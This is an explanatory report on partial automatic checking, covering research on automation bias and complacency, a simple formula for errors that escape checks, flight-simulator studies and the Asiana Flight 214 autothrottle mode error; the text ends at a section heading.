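# Oversight with partial checks: what happens to the errors no automatic check covers

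## What partial checking is and the two ways it can mislead

Partial checking is the use of automatic tests that can detect some kinds of errors in a piece of work but not others. Nearly all automatic checking is partial. A spelling checker, a cockpit alarm, the tests a programmer runs on new code and the scoring program an AI company uses to train a language model each detect only certain kinds of errors. People, or other AI systems, have to find the rest.

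A bank transfer in euros is an everyday example of partial checking. The payer enters the recipient's account number, the IBAN, which contains two check digits computed from the other characters. If the payer gets one character wrong, the digits no longer fit and the bank's software rejects the number, but it accepts a valid number that belongs to the wrong person. Since October 2025, a second check has addressed part of this problem. *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (Banco de España, 2025) explains that the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name and number belong together, and the payer then sees "match", "close match", "no match" or "verification not possible". The payer can go ahead whatever the result, and the money goes to the number entered. A payer who types 1,500 euros instead of 150, or who pays the same invoice twice, still gets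 a match because neither check covers these errors.

### Covered errors, uncovered errors and silence

A check is any automatic test, alarm, marker or score that can signal a particular kind of error. Errors of the kinds its designers built it to detect are covered, and all others are uncovered. The check's coverage is the share of errors that are covered. In euro transfers, a mismatched name is now a covered error, but a mistyped amount is still uncovered. Coverage depends on the errors people make as well as on the software. An office that scans its account numbers and types its amounts by hand makes mostly uncovered errors. If it typed the account numbers and scanned the amounts instead, most of its errors would be covered, even with the same bank.

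A check can also fail. If the payee's bank returns a match for the wrong person, the error was of exactly the kind the check exists to catch, and no signal came. To the payer this looks the same as an uncovered error, since in both cases there is an error and silence. ("Verification not possible" is a useful exception, because the payer at least learns that no comparison took place. Most checks have no such message.)

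The difference affects how to fix the problem, because a better detector reduces failures but not uncovered errors. It also affects how to interpret accuracy figures. Suppose 60 of every 100 errors are covered and the check signals 50 of those 60. Its makers can truthfully report that it detects 83% of the errors they designed it for. But 50 of the 100 errors still produce no signal, and 40 of those are of kinds the makers didn't design it to detect.

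Some uncovered errors leave no trace in the work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal drafting with AI, compares a fabricated citation with a controlling precedent that the AI system left out. A lawyer can look up the citation in a legal database, but nothing in the draft points to the missing precedent, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. The paper calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. Research on how people work with automation uses these terms for what the user does in response to the automated aid, and the rest of this report uses them in that sense.

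Skitka's *Automation*, a NASA report on simulated flying tasks and other decisions, defines two kinds of error people make when using automated aids. An omission error happens when someone fails to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. A commission error happens when someone follows the aid's instruction or warning without verifying it, or despite contradictory information. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* describes the behaviour itself, whether or not it leads to an error. Compliance is acting because the aid signals, and reliance is taking no action because the aid is silent. According to Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance leads to omission errors.

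Wrong suggestions can cause many commission errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Errors that no check covers, however, involve only reliance, because they never produce a signal to comply with.

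How far people should rely on the absence of an alert depends, in principle, only on the negative predictive value, which is the probability that there is no problem given no alert. Compliance with an alert should depend on the positive predictive value, the probability that there is a problem given an alert. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested whether people keep the two apart. Sixty students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3, and in some blocks of trials a red or green cue before each picture predicted whether it contained one. Changing how often the green cue was right, from 75% to 95%, did not affect how far students went along with the red cue. But the red cue's accuracy did affect whether they relied on the green one. When the red cue was right 75% of the time, students did not rely on the green cue at all, although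 it was right 90% of the time. They did rely on it when the red cue was right 95% of the time.

So false alarms made people less willing to trust the all-clear. This has an awkward implication for partial checks. A false alarm is usually easy for the user to see, whereas an uncovered error lowers the value of silence without anyone noticing until the damage turns up. A check with few false alarms and poor coverage may therefore attract more reliance than it deserves. (The students got feedback after every trial, which users outside a laboratory rarely do, so this is an extrapolation.)

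Complacency and automation bias also help explain these errors. Complacency is monitoring an automated task less than its failures warrant, and so missing them. Automation bias is relying on an aid's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treated them as overlapping phenomena that both centre on attention. It found complacency in both experts and novices when several tasks competed for their attention, and simple practice did not remove it.

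Alberdi and colleagues noted that researchers have no agreed definition or measure of complacency, and that the term puts the blame on the operator. They cited Moray, who argued that the problem often lies in the tool, and Wickens and Dixon, who argued that busy people knowingly rely on an imperfect aid to save effort for other work. It seems safer to measure the misses first and leave open what the person was thinking.

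Most laboratory studies of omission errors test failed checks. In Skitka's simulation, the monitor prompted participants about 94 of 100 events, and the six it missed were of the same three types as the rest. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) used a similar design but came closer to the uncovered case. In that study, 120 medical students in Australia each prescribed medicines for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list of medicines included one that the patient should not have been prescribed. With no alerts available, students missed 49.1% of these errors. When the system alerted them to the error, they still prescribed the medicine in 8.3% of cases. When the system had alerts but gave none for the error, they missed 77.8%.

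The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always consult the built-in drug reference. They did not tell them which kinds of error the system could detect. The students therefore could not tell a failed check from an uncovered error, so the 77.8% figure is a reasonable proxy for either. One limitation is that whenever the system did not flag the real error, it also raised a false alert about a safe medicine on the same list. Some students may have missed the error because they were dealing with the false alert, or because they thought they had already found the problem.

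### Selection and reliance

Partial checks can mislead at two points. The first is selection, when someone uses the checks to decide which outputs to produce or keep, before any reviewer has seen the work. Suppose an editor receives three drafts and picks the one with the fewest spelling mistakes. If spelling is unrelated to factual accuracy, the chosen draft has about as many factual mistakes as the rejected ones. If writers who are careful about spelling are also careful about facts, it has fewer. But if the writers know how the editor chooses and spend time on spelling that they would have spent on facts, factual mistakes increase. Selection can therefore reduce or increase the errors the checks don't cover, depending on how those errors are related to the covered ones in the available outputs, and the effect can change as producers adapt. Training a language model on an automatic score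 makes this kind of selection repeatedly.

Reliance comes afterwards, and concerns how hard people look at items the checks haven't marked. Alberdi and colleagues described several ways an alerting tool can make people miss more errors. A user who has learned that unmarked items are usually fine may reasonably search them less. A user may also stop acting on borderline signs without a prompt, even though those signs would once have been enough. False prompts also take time to examine, which leaves less time for everything else. This lost time lets unmarked errors through too, but it is not reliance in Meyer's sense, since the user draws no conclusion from the absence of a prompt and may distrust the tool completely.

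### Counting what gets past

A short formula keeps track of the result:

missed share = c × m_c + (1 − c) × m_u

Here c is coverage, m_c is the share of covered errors that go uncaught, and m_u is the same share for uncovered errors. Reliance raises m_u. Selection changes the number of each kind of error, and so changes c.

Suppose an automatic check covers 60 out of 100 errors. Without the check, reviewers miss 30% of both covered and uncovered errors, or 30 in total. With the check, only 3 of the 60 covered errors get through (m_c is 5%), so the new total depends on how many of the other 40 get through.

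| Situation | Covered errors missed | Uncovered errors missed | Total | Uncovered share of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 18 | 12 | 30 | 40% |
| Check, m_u stays at 30% | 3 | 12 | 15 | 80% |
| Check, m_u rises to 60% | 3 | 24 | 27 | 89% |
| Check, m_u rises to 67.5% | 3 | 27 | 30 | 90% |

If attention stays as it was, the check halves the misses. If reviewers become twice as likely to miss an uncovered error, nearly all of that gain disappears. The check breaks even when reviewers miss 27 of the 40 uncovered errors (m_u = 67.5%), and above that rate it increases total misses.

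The last column shows how the mix of misses changes. At an m_u of 60%, the total falls from 30 to 27, but the share that are uncovered errors rises from four in ten to nearly nine in ten. The number of missed uncovered errors doubles from 12 to 24, so the people they harm are worse off even though the system has improved on average. Alberdi and colleagues noted that a medical aid might likewise reduce the risk for the average patient but increase it for the average patient of a certain age or ethnic group.

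The example assumes that reviewers miss 3 covered errors however carefully they search the parts where the check gives no signal. That is fair if the check signalled those errors and the reviewers dismissed the signals, as Lyell's students sometimes did. But the check may instead have failed to signal 10 covered errors, of which the reviewers found 7 because they miss 30% of errors without a signal. If they missed 60% of such errors, they would find only 4. They would then miss 6 covered errors and 24 uncovered ones, and the benefit would already be gone.

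*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI checks on payments in the US food-assistance programme, distinguishes the errors the AI could detect, the chance that it flags them, and the chance that staff correct what it flags. When staff also gave unflagged cases an ordinary review, 25 jurisdictions reached the target if the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors, and 27 if it flagged all of them. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, the numbers were 17 and 21. The combined arrangement was vulnerable when staff failed to act correctly on a flag, because flagged cases got no ordinary review afterwards.

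The example also assumes that people find both kinds of error equally hard to catch, which is often untrue. Programmers tend to automate the checks that are easy to specify, and these may cover the errors people were already catching. Suppose that without a check reviewers miss 20% of the covered errors and 45% of the uncovered ones. They again miss 30 errors in total (12 covered and 18 uncovered). With the check, and no change in attention, the total falls to 21 instead of 15. The break-even miss rate for uncovered errors is still 67.5%, but reviewers now start much closer to it. Their miss rate only has to rise by half to reach it from 45%, whereas it had to more than double from 30%.

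Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, used a similar formula to make a related point about software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. For each class of case, they split the reader's probability of missing a cancer by whether the software had marked it. In their example, which used invented numbers of a realistic size, 90% of the cancers were easy to see. Making the software ten times less likely to fail on those lowered the overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult 10% lowered it to 17.1%. Readers missed 18% of the easy cancers without a correct mark and 14% with one, so better marking could help only a little. For difficult cancers, the figures were 90% and 40%. In the terms used above, extra coverage lowers the miss rate for the newly covered errors by the gap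 between m_u and m_c for those errors, and an average over all errors can hide which ones have a wide gap.

Selection changes the number of covered and uncovered errors. Suppose people produce their work with the check in mind, so that covered errors drop from 60 to 20 while uncovered errors grow from 40 to 60. The total falls from 100 to 80, and coverage falls from 60% to 25% even though the check hasn't changed. If m_c is 5% and m_u is still 30%, reviewers miss 19 errors. If m_u has also risen to 60%, they miss 37, which is more than the 30 they missed without the check, when there were more errors to find.

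The formula can also be applied to real figures. Lyell and colleagues' students missed 49.1% of errors unaided, 8.3% of errors that raised an alert and 77.8% of errors that the alert system didn't flag. If flagged errors count as covered and unflagged ones as uncovered, an alert system with 60% coverage would bring the overall miss rate down to about 36%. The break-even coverage is about 41%, below which these students would have done better with no alerts. The calculation assumes that the 77.8% would stay the same as coverage changed, which it probably would not. Strigini and colleagues warned that people may grow less attentive as a tool gets better, so miss rates from one version of it are a good guide only to small changes.

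## Flight-simulator experiments with imperfect automatic monitors

Whether a partial check reduces the total number of misses depends largely on how much less carefully people look once they have it. Psychologists began to measure this in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when airlines and air traffic authorities were automating more of their monitoring. In their experiments, a volunteer works at a simulator while an automatic monitor checks some of the instruments and occasionally fails to signal a problem that is visible on the screen.

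### Flying by hand while a monitor watches the engines

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly four 30-minute sessions on a desktop simulation. Participants manually kept a moving target centred (the tracking task) and managed the fuel, while an automatic routine monitored the engine instruments for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For the others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

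Participants whose routine had constant reliability detected 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose routine varied in reliability detected 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes with the automation. Average reliability probably doesn't explain it, because the varying routine's average lay between the two constant levels. The change in reliability seems to have mattered. One plausible reason is that each period of low reliability gave people a new reason to look at the engines, while people with a constant routine settled into a habit.

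In a second experiment, participants only monitored the engines, with no tracking or fuel to manage. They detected nearly all the failures, regardless of the routine's reliability, so the malfunctions were easy enough to see. Boredom is also a poor explanation for the earlier misses, since watching gauges is duller with nothing else to do.

The two experiments differed in whether other tasks competed for the participants' attention. A tracking target drifts as soon as the pilot stops correcting it, and the pilot sees the drift immediately. The engine panel mostly runs without the pilot's help, and the pilot may not notice any consequence of missing a malfunction there. Under pressure, it is natural for pilots to spend less time on the engines and more on the target. According to the attention account of complacency, people with too much to watch shift their attention from the automated task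 to the manual ones.

Even the constant routine in that study failed repeatedly, but a real monitor may fail only once in months. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, therefore had the automation fail only once in a session, either early or late. Participants who had several tasks were less likely to notice the failure if it came late.

Detection rates do not show where people were looking, so the shift of attention was still an inference. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested it more directly by recording the eye movements of air traffic controllers, who had an aid that warned of aircraft on course to come too close. When the aid missed a conflict, controllers were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the aid. Those who missed it had looked at the radar display less often. This supports the attention account with evidence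 from professionals.

### The same events with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, asked whether people miss more with a monitor than without one, whereas Parasuraman and colleagues had compared two kinds of monitor. They had 80 students fly eight simulated flights of 8 minutes 20 seconds each, half of them with an automated aid. Skitka's NASA report gives the details.

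The screen had four parts. In the first, the student tracked a moving circle with a joystick, which took the most sustained attention. In the second, a symbol moved across a map, and the student pressed a button whenever it passed a marked point. The third showed four gauges, and the student pressed a button when one occasionally moved into a red zone. The fourth was reserved for the aid, which announced these events and told the student what to do. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but that the other instruments were always accurate. A student who watched the map and the gauges therefore had the information needed to catch the aid's mistakes.

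The aid gave no prompt for six events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average and so responded to 59%. Students without it missed 0.18 and responded to 97%. (The report's discussion gives 65% for the aided group. This looks like a slip, since 65% is the share of the aid's wrong directions that students followed.)

The aid also improved performance on the events it handled correctly, and there were many more of those.

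| What the aid did | Number of events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The figure of "about 6" in the third row follows from the totals. Students without the aid had nothing to mislead them at the moments when it was wrong. Students with the aid gained about 11 events where it was right and lost about 2 where it was silent and about 4 where it was wrong, for a net gain of 5 events. But their miss rate on the silent events rose from 3% to 41%.

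A correct prompt raised the share of events handled correctly by about 13 percentage points, and silence lowered it by about 38. These figures also give a rough break-even point: leaving wrong prompts aside, an aid with these effects would have to signal about three-quarters of all events to do more good than harm. The break-even point for Lyell's medical students was about 41%. It is higher here because the flight students did so well without help on the events the aid missed that their performance had further to fall.

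The calculation is approximate because the experimenters scored the two kinds of event differently. They counted any response to the six silent events as noticing, even a press of the wrong button, but counted only correct responses to the 88 others. This may be why students without the aid scored 97% on the silent events and only 82% on the others, although both sets looked the same to them. The comparison between groups is still fair, since the same rules applied to both.

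The students underestimated the aid, so too much trust does not by itself explain their misses. On average they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and only three of the 40 called it completely reliable. They missed more of the events it didn't announce if they felt that it took responsibility off them or made them more accurate (the correlation was 0.44 in each case). So the misses were related to how students used the aid, even though most of them knew it was fallible. According to slides published by the National Academies, how much people say they trust automation correlates positively, but often weakly, with how much they depend on it. A survey of users' trust is therefore a weak guide to what they will miss.

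The tracking scores do not fit the attention account well. If the aided students had moved their attention from the gauges to the tracking task, they should have tracked better, but there was no significant difference. Nor did they find the work easier. The scores may have varied too much to show a small improvement, or the students may have used the aid to do less work rather than to concentrate on tracking. Skitka favoured this second kind of explanation in an interview for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The article described people as taking mental short cuts and compared working with a computer to working in a group, where individuals tend to slacken because others share the job. However, the aided students said they had tried as hard as the others. Shifted attention and reduced effort could both be partly right. The near-perfect detection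 in Parasuraman's second experiment suggests that competing tasks matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that people spend all the time they save on those tasks.

Adding a second person might not help if people slacken because they are sharing the work. Skitka also tested this, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped watch for events and solved multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. On average, the crews missed 1.85 of six unsignalled events, and pairs did no better than individuals. The experimenters also told some crews that they must verify the aid's directions, and explained to others how people tend to over-rely on such aids. The explanation reduced the number of wrong directions that crews followed, but none of these measures reduced the number of unsignalled events they missed. A trained user can verify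 a wrong direction when it appears, but to catch an unsignalled event, the user has to keep looking even when the aid's part of the screen gives no reason to.

### Missing advice and wrong advice

Several researchers have asked whether an automated aid does more harm when it gives a wrong answer or when it gives none. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, had participants diagnose problems in a simulated process-control system. Two groups had an aid that gave correct advice for several trials and then failed without warning, giving one group a wrong answer and the other no answer. A third group had no aid.

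Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. When advice was missing, participants took longer and were somewhat less accurate. Both groups met their first failure after the same run of good advice, so they had equal reason to expect one. This separated the effect of the type of failure from the effect of how much people expected it, which earlier comparisons had not done.

The modest effect of missing advice doesn't show that a check's silence is safe. A user who expects a diagnosis on every trial can probably tell that something is wrong when none appears. But most partial checks are normally silent, so the absence of a red underline doesn't alert a reader to an error the checker missed.

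The ranking also seems to depend on the task. Skitka's aided students followed 65% of the aid's wrong directions and missed 41% of the events it did not flag, which fits the pattern in Wickens's experiment. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (2018) used a simulated baggage-screening task in which some participants had an aid that tended to miss targets and others had one that tended to raise false alarms. The two kinds of error did not generally differ in their effects on speed or accuracy.

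Professional pilots also follow wrong signals. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the crew-alerting system displayed a false message of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, and afterwards they said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

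### An air traffic experiment that found no extra misses

The clearest evidence against a general complacency effect is older than most of these studies. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) expected people with a computer aid to become dependent on it and to get worse at finding what it missed as the session went on. Forty students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. The screen always showed 16 aircraft on two flight paths, and the students had to compare altitudes continually to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude.

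For half the students, an aid announced 22 of these 24 pairs. It missed one during the first half-hour and one near the end. The 20 students with the aid detected 35 of the 40 pairs it missed (two per student), or 87.5%. Students without it detected 36 of the same 40, or 90%. The aided students took longer to find the first missed pair, 28.2 seconds against 14.1. By the end of the session, the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant. The extra delay shrank over time, although the researchers had expected it to grow.

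The experiment was small. If we treat the 40 opportunities in each group as independent, the results are compatible with the aid raising the miss rate by up to about 16 percentage points or lowering it by up to about 11. They rule out an effect as large as the 38 points in Skitka's experiment, at least for this task.

The attention account could explain why Thackray and Touchstone's students did well. They had no joystick to hold steady and no fuel to manage, and everything they had to watch was on one radar screen. People also did well in Parasuraman's monitoring-only experiment, which was similar in this respect. Thackray and Touchstone thought the aided students might have stayed attentive because they had been told that catching the aid's misses was an important part of the job. But Skitka's students had also been told that their aid could miss events, and the warning did little for them.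 The number of competing tasks therefore seems the better explanation, although the studies differed in too many other ways for the comparison to settle it.

Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers missed more conflicts with an aid than without one, so the problem can also occur in air traffic work. Results in other fields also vary. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a meta-analysis of research on drivers of partly automated cars, describes earlier findings as mixed. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies and describes research on modern workplaces with AI as still limited. The simulator results are best read as showing what can happen under particular conditions, and the percentages should not be applied to other jobs.

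### Is it a mistake to look less often?

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people monitor machines, objected to judging complacency by missed failures. Someone with several instruments can't watch them all at once, so they have to look at one and then another, and even a perfect plan for doing this will miss some brief events. If an instrument rarely needs attention, the best plan may be to look at it rarely. To show that someone was complacent, a researcher would need to know how often that person should have looked.

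Skitka's experiment shows the force of this. A single look at a gauge catches any fault that began recently enough to be still visible. Looking is worth the effort if

r × d × L > k

where r is the number of unsignalled faults per second, d is how many seconds each one stays visible, L is the cost of missing one and k is the cost of a look. The eight flights lasted 4,000 seconds in all, and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the student did nothing. For simplicity, suppose that every event lasted ten seconds. Without the aid, events came about every 40 seconds, so a student would find one in roughly every four looks. With the aid, there were six unsignalled events in 4,000 seconds, or one for about every 67 looks. Each look had become far less productive, and it still took time from the tracking task. Whether students were wrong to look less depends on how much worse a missed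 event is than a brief lapse in tracking. Without a value for each, no one can say whether 59% is too low.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addresses this challenge by assigning costs to how people divide their attention in a flight simulation. In the model, the best sampling plan did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Yet in data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a more costly way than they needed to, which suggests they were not simply adapting sensibly to its reliability.

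The inequality above shows one way that reliability could have made no difference to the best plan. If a look is worthwhile, it is worth repeating each time a new fault could have appeared. Better automation lowers r, but the best plan changes only when r × d × L falls below k. If a missed fault is serious enough, the best plan can therefore include as much looking with a very reliable monitor as with a moderately reliable one. When r × d × L is below k, there is no point in looking at all, and Moray's operator is right to look away.

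The gap between 33% and 82% is also hard to explain as sensible sampling. Averaged over the high and low groups, the constant routines left about as many malfunctions for people to find as the varying one did, so detection should have been similar if people had looked in proportion to the number of faults. A defender of Moray could reply that a monitor whose performance keeps changing gives people good reason to be wary, whatever its average. That may be so, but the defender would then be accepting that people respond to the failures they have recently noticed rather than to the true rate of failure.

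Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made the more basic complaint that "complacency" explains nothing. An investigator finds that a pilot missed a warning sign, concludes that the pilot was complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason for the miss. This only renames the event. The explanation is also almost impossible to refute, since any miss can count as evidence of complacency, and it leads people to apply a laboratory term to accidents with very different causes.

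*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* replied by tying complacency to attention and to conditions that researchers can vary. On this account, people should miss more failures when manual tasks compete with the automated one, and few or none when they don't. People who miss a failure should also have looked less at the place where it was visible. Both predictions were falsifiable, and the experiments by Parasuraman and by Metzger supported them. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) simulated the behaviour with a simple neural network. The network reproduced the basic complacency effect, the effects of varying reliability and of task complexity, and the benefit of occasionally handing the task back to the operator. This at least shows that the pattern can arise from ordinary learning, without any flaw of character.

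The reply works for the experiments, where researchers compare groups and know what each group could see. It works much less well after an accident, when an investigator has one missed signal and no comparison, and Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism still seems right there. To use the term, an investigator would need independent evidence of where the person was looking and a standard for how often they should have looked.

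### Errors the monitor was never built to detect

Nearly all of these experiments tested what happens when a check fails. Errors that no check covers differ from such failures in ways that could make people either more or less vigilant.

One difference is in what people learn from experience. Parasuraman's participants were much better at detecting failures when the automatic routine had periods of low reliability, and training that exposes people to failures relies on a similar effect. But a spelling checker that finds every misspelling never has such a period, however many wrong dates it misses. Its user sees the steady reliability that went with poor detection in the simulator.

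Another difference is how easily people could find the errors unaided. Skitka's students caught 97% of the silent events without the aid because the answer was always on the screen. Many uncovered errors are much harder to find, even for someone looking for them. If a reviewer would have missed most of them anyway, relying on the check can add fewer misses, so a rise of 38 percentage points may be an overestimate for such errors or even arithmetically impossible.

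On the other hand, people who know what a check leaves out can direct their attention there. Thackray and Touchstone's experiment incidentally tested this. Besides aircraft at matching altitudes, the students had to watch for a malfunction in which three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude. The aid never flagged these malfunctions, and the experimenters had told the students that it was for detecting aircraft at the same altitude. The 40 students missed none of the 480 malfunctions (12 per session), and those with the aid found them as quickly as those without it.

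This is encouraging, but the errors were very easy to notice. Three Xs replaced a number about every ten minutes, and the students knew exactly what to look for. None of these experiments tested an uncovered error that was rare and hard to see, or one that people wrongly believed the aid would catch. Outside the laboratory, people can easily form such mistaken beliefs, especially when an automatic system protects them in some modes and not in others.

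## Protection that works in some modes and not in others: Asiana Flight 214

*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, defines a mode error as acting in a way that would suit a device in one mode when it is in another. Typing a password with caps lock on is a simple example. The chapter treats mode errors as a breakdown of person and machine together, because they require both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes.

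Unlike caps lock, which changes only when someone presses the key, many cockpit modes also change by themselves, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude. Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how airline pilots coped with this in research for NASA, including the paper "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" Pilots can hardly be expected to memorise all the rules for these changes. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) describes a NASA study of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, an airliner with 289 rules governing changes between vertical modes. The pilots' training material documented fewer than half of them. Sarter's *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks* reviews 20 years of research and lists poor feedback and inadequate mental models of the automation among the main causes of mode errors.

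The mode can determine whether a protection operates at all, so the same error may be covered at one moment and uncovered a minute later, with no difference in what the user hears. The monitors in the simulator experiments missed some faults, but they were built to detect the same kinds of fault throughout.

### The approach to San Francisco

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flying from Seoul as Asiana Airlines Flight 214 hit the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died and 49 were seriously injured, according to *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who had moved from the Airbus A320 and was still training on the 777. The captain beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time, and a first officer watched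 from a seat behind them. The weather was clear, but the radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to manage the descent without it.

The 777's autothrottle has motors that move the thrust levers. In speed mode, it adds or removes thrust to keep the airspeed the pilots have selected. In some other modes, the autopilot controls speed instead, by raising or lowering the nose.

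Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* reproduces the accident report's timeline. Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was about 400 feet too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change. But he had recently set the target altitude to 3,000 feet, the height the crew would climb to if they abandoned the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the autopilot raised the nose and the autothrottle pushed the thrust levers forward to climb. About three seconds later, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers back to idle.

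Overriding the levers in flight level change puts the autothrottle into HOLD. In this mode, the motors have no power and the levers stay where the pilot leaves them. That makes sense while the autopilot is controlling speed by raising or lowering the nose, but the pilot had just disconnected the autopilot, so nothing automatic was controlling speed. The label at the top of each pilot's main display changed from THR to HOLD, with a green box around it for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed.

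The crew nearly took the autothrottle out of HOLD by accident. Asiana pilots had an informal practice on visual approaches of switching off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then switching the monitoring pilot's back on. With the autopilot off, having both off at once would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode. The crew said they had followed the practice, but the recorder showed that the instructor had switched off only one. Boeing's manuals did not mention that having both off reset the autothrottle, according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the investigation.

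The table starts about five seconds after the change to HOLD.

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | about 1,300 | 165 | The pilot flying sets a target speed of 137 knots |
| 55 | 1,000 | 151 | The aircraft is still too high |
| 35 | 500 | 137 | Speed is on target, with the engines at idle |
| 19 | 219 | 122 | The runway's guidance lights turn all red: far too low |
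| 11 | 124 | 114 | A low-speed alert sounds |
| 7 | about 90 | 110 | The instructor says "speed" and pushes the levers forward |
| 3 | 39 | 103 | Speed reaches its lowest point, with the stall warning active |
| 0 | at the seawall | 106 | The aircraft hits |

For the first half of this period, the crew wanted the speed to fall. At 500 feet it was exactly right, so a glance at the airspeed would have reassured them. Over the next 25 seconds, the speed fell by almost a knot a second. In speed mode, the autothrottle would have started adding thrust to stop the fall.

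The instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed, and the pilot flying took at least 24, according to an NTSB investigator's account in AeroSafety World. The instructor remembered seeing 120 knots at around 200 feet and thinking that the autothrottle might not be working.

The low-speed alert worked, but it came late. The NTSB's full accident report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), explains that the alert was designed to prevent stalls in cruise. An aircraft at cruising height has room to recover, but Flight 214 was 124 feet above the water, and its engines needed several seconds to build up thrust. Low speed was a covered error in that an alarm existed for it, but the alarm's threshold suited cruise rather than landing.

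### What the pilots thought would happen

The pilot flying told investigators that the autothrottle always maintained the selected speed as long as it was on. He thought it would take over again when he let go of the levers and would apply full thrust if the speed fell to the minimum, much like a protection on the Airbus he used to fly.

He was nearly right, because the 777 has a "wake-up" feature that engages an inactive autothrottle when the aircraft gets too slow, and his simulator training had included a demonstration of it. With landing flaps, the threshold on this flight was 124 knots, 8 knots below the reference landing speed. The aircraft passed that speed about 20 seconds before impact, but wake-up does not operate in HOLD. An article published by Informa Markets describes this as a paradox, because the autothrottle would have woken up if it had been disconnected instead of connected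 and in HOLD.

Other pilots had similar gaps in their knowledge. Investigators asked four of Asiana's 777 instructor captains about nearly the same sequence of actions. Two correctly said that the autothrottle would go into HOLD, one didn't know, and one thought it would stay in speed mode and push the levers forward again. An instructor who had taught in Asiana's 777 simulators since 2006 said he first learned of the missing protection in 2012, from an update to Boeing's manual.

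Robert Sumwalt, a board member and former airline pilot, argued that the misunderstanding was common well beyond Asiana. In 2010, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) test pilot with 500 hours on the 777 was alarmed when the autothrottle on a Boeing 787 let the speed fall in the same combination of modes. Boeing then clarified the 787's manuals but not the 777's, although the logic was essentially the same. Sumwalt also asked the head of 777 training at a large airline, who, according to FlightGlobal, didn't think crews widely knew about this behavior. These few examples were gathered after a crash, so they can't show what share of pilots were mistaken, but they do suggest that the error wasn't peculiar to one pilot.

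Asiana's chief 777 pilot said that Boeing's operating manual contained the limit, though the airline's training curriculum did not. A ground instructor had also warned the pilot's class about it, calling it an "anomaly". AOPA's *'The human must be the boss'* reports Sumwalt's complaint that a pilot could work out the rule by piecing the documents together, but that nobody had presented it clearly.

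### Looking at the mode and understanding it

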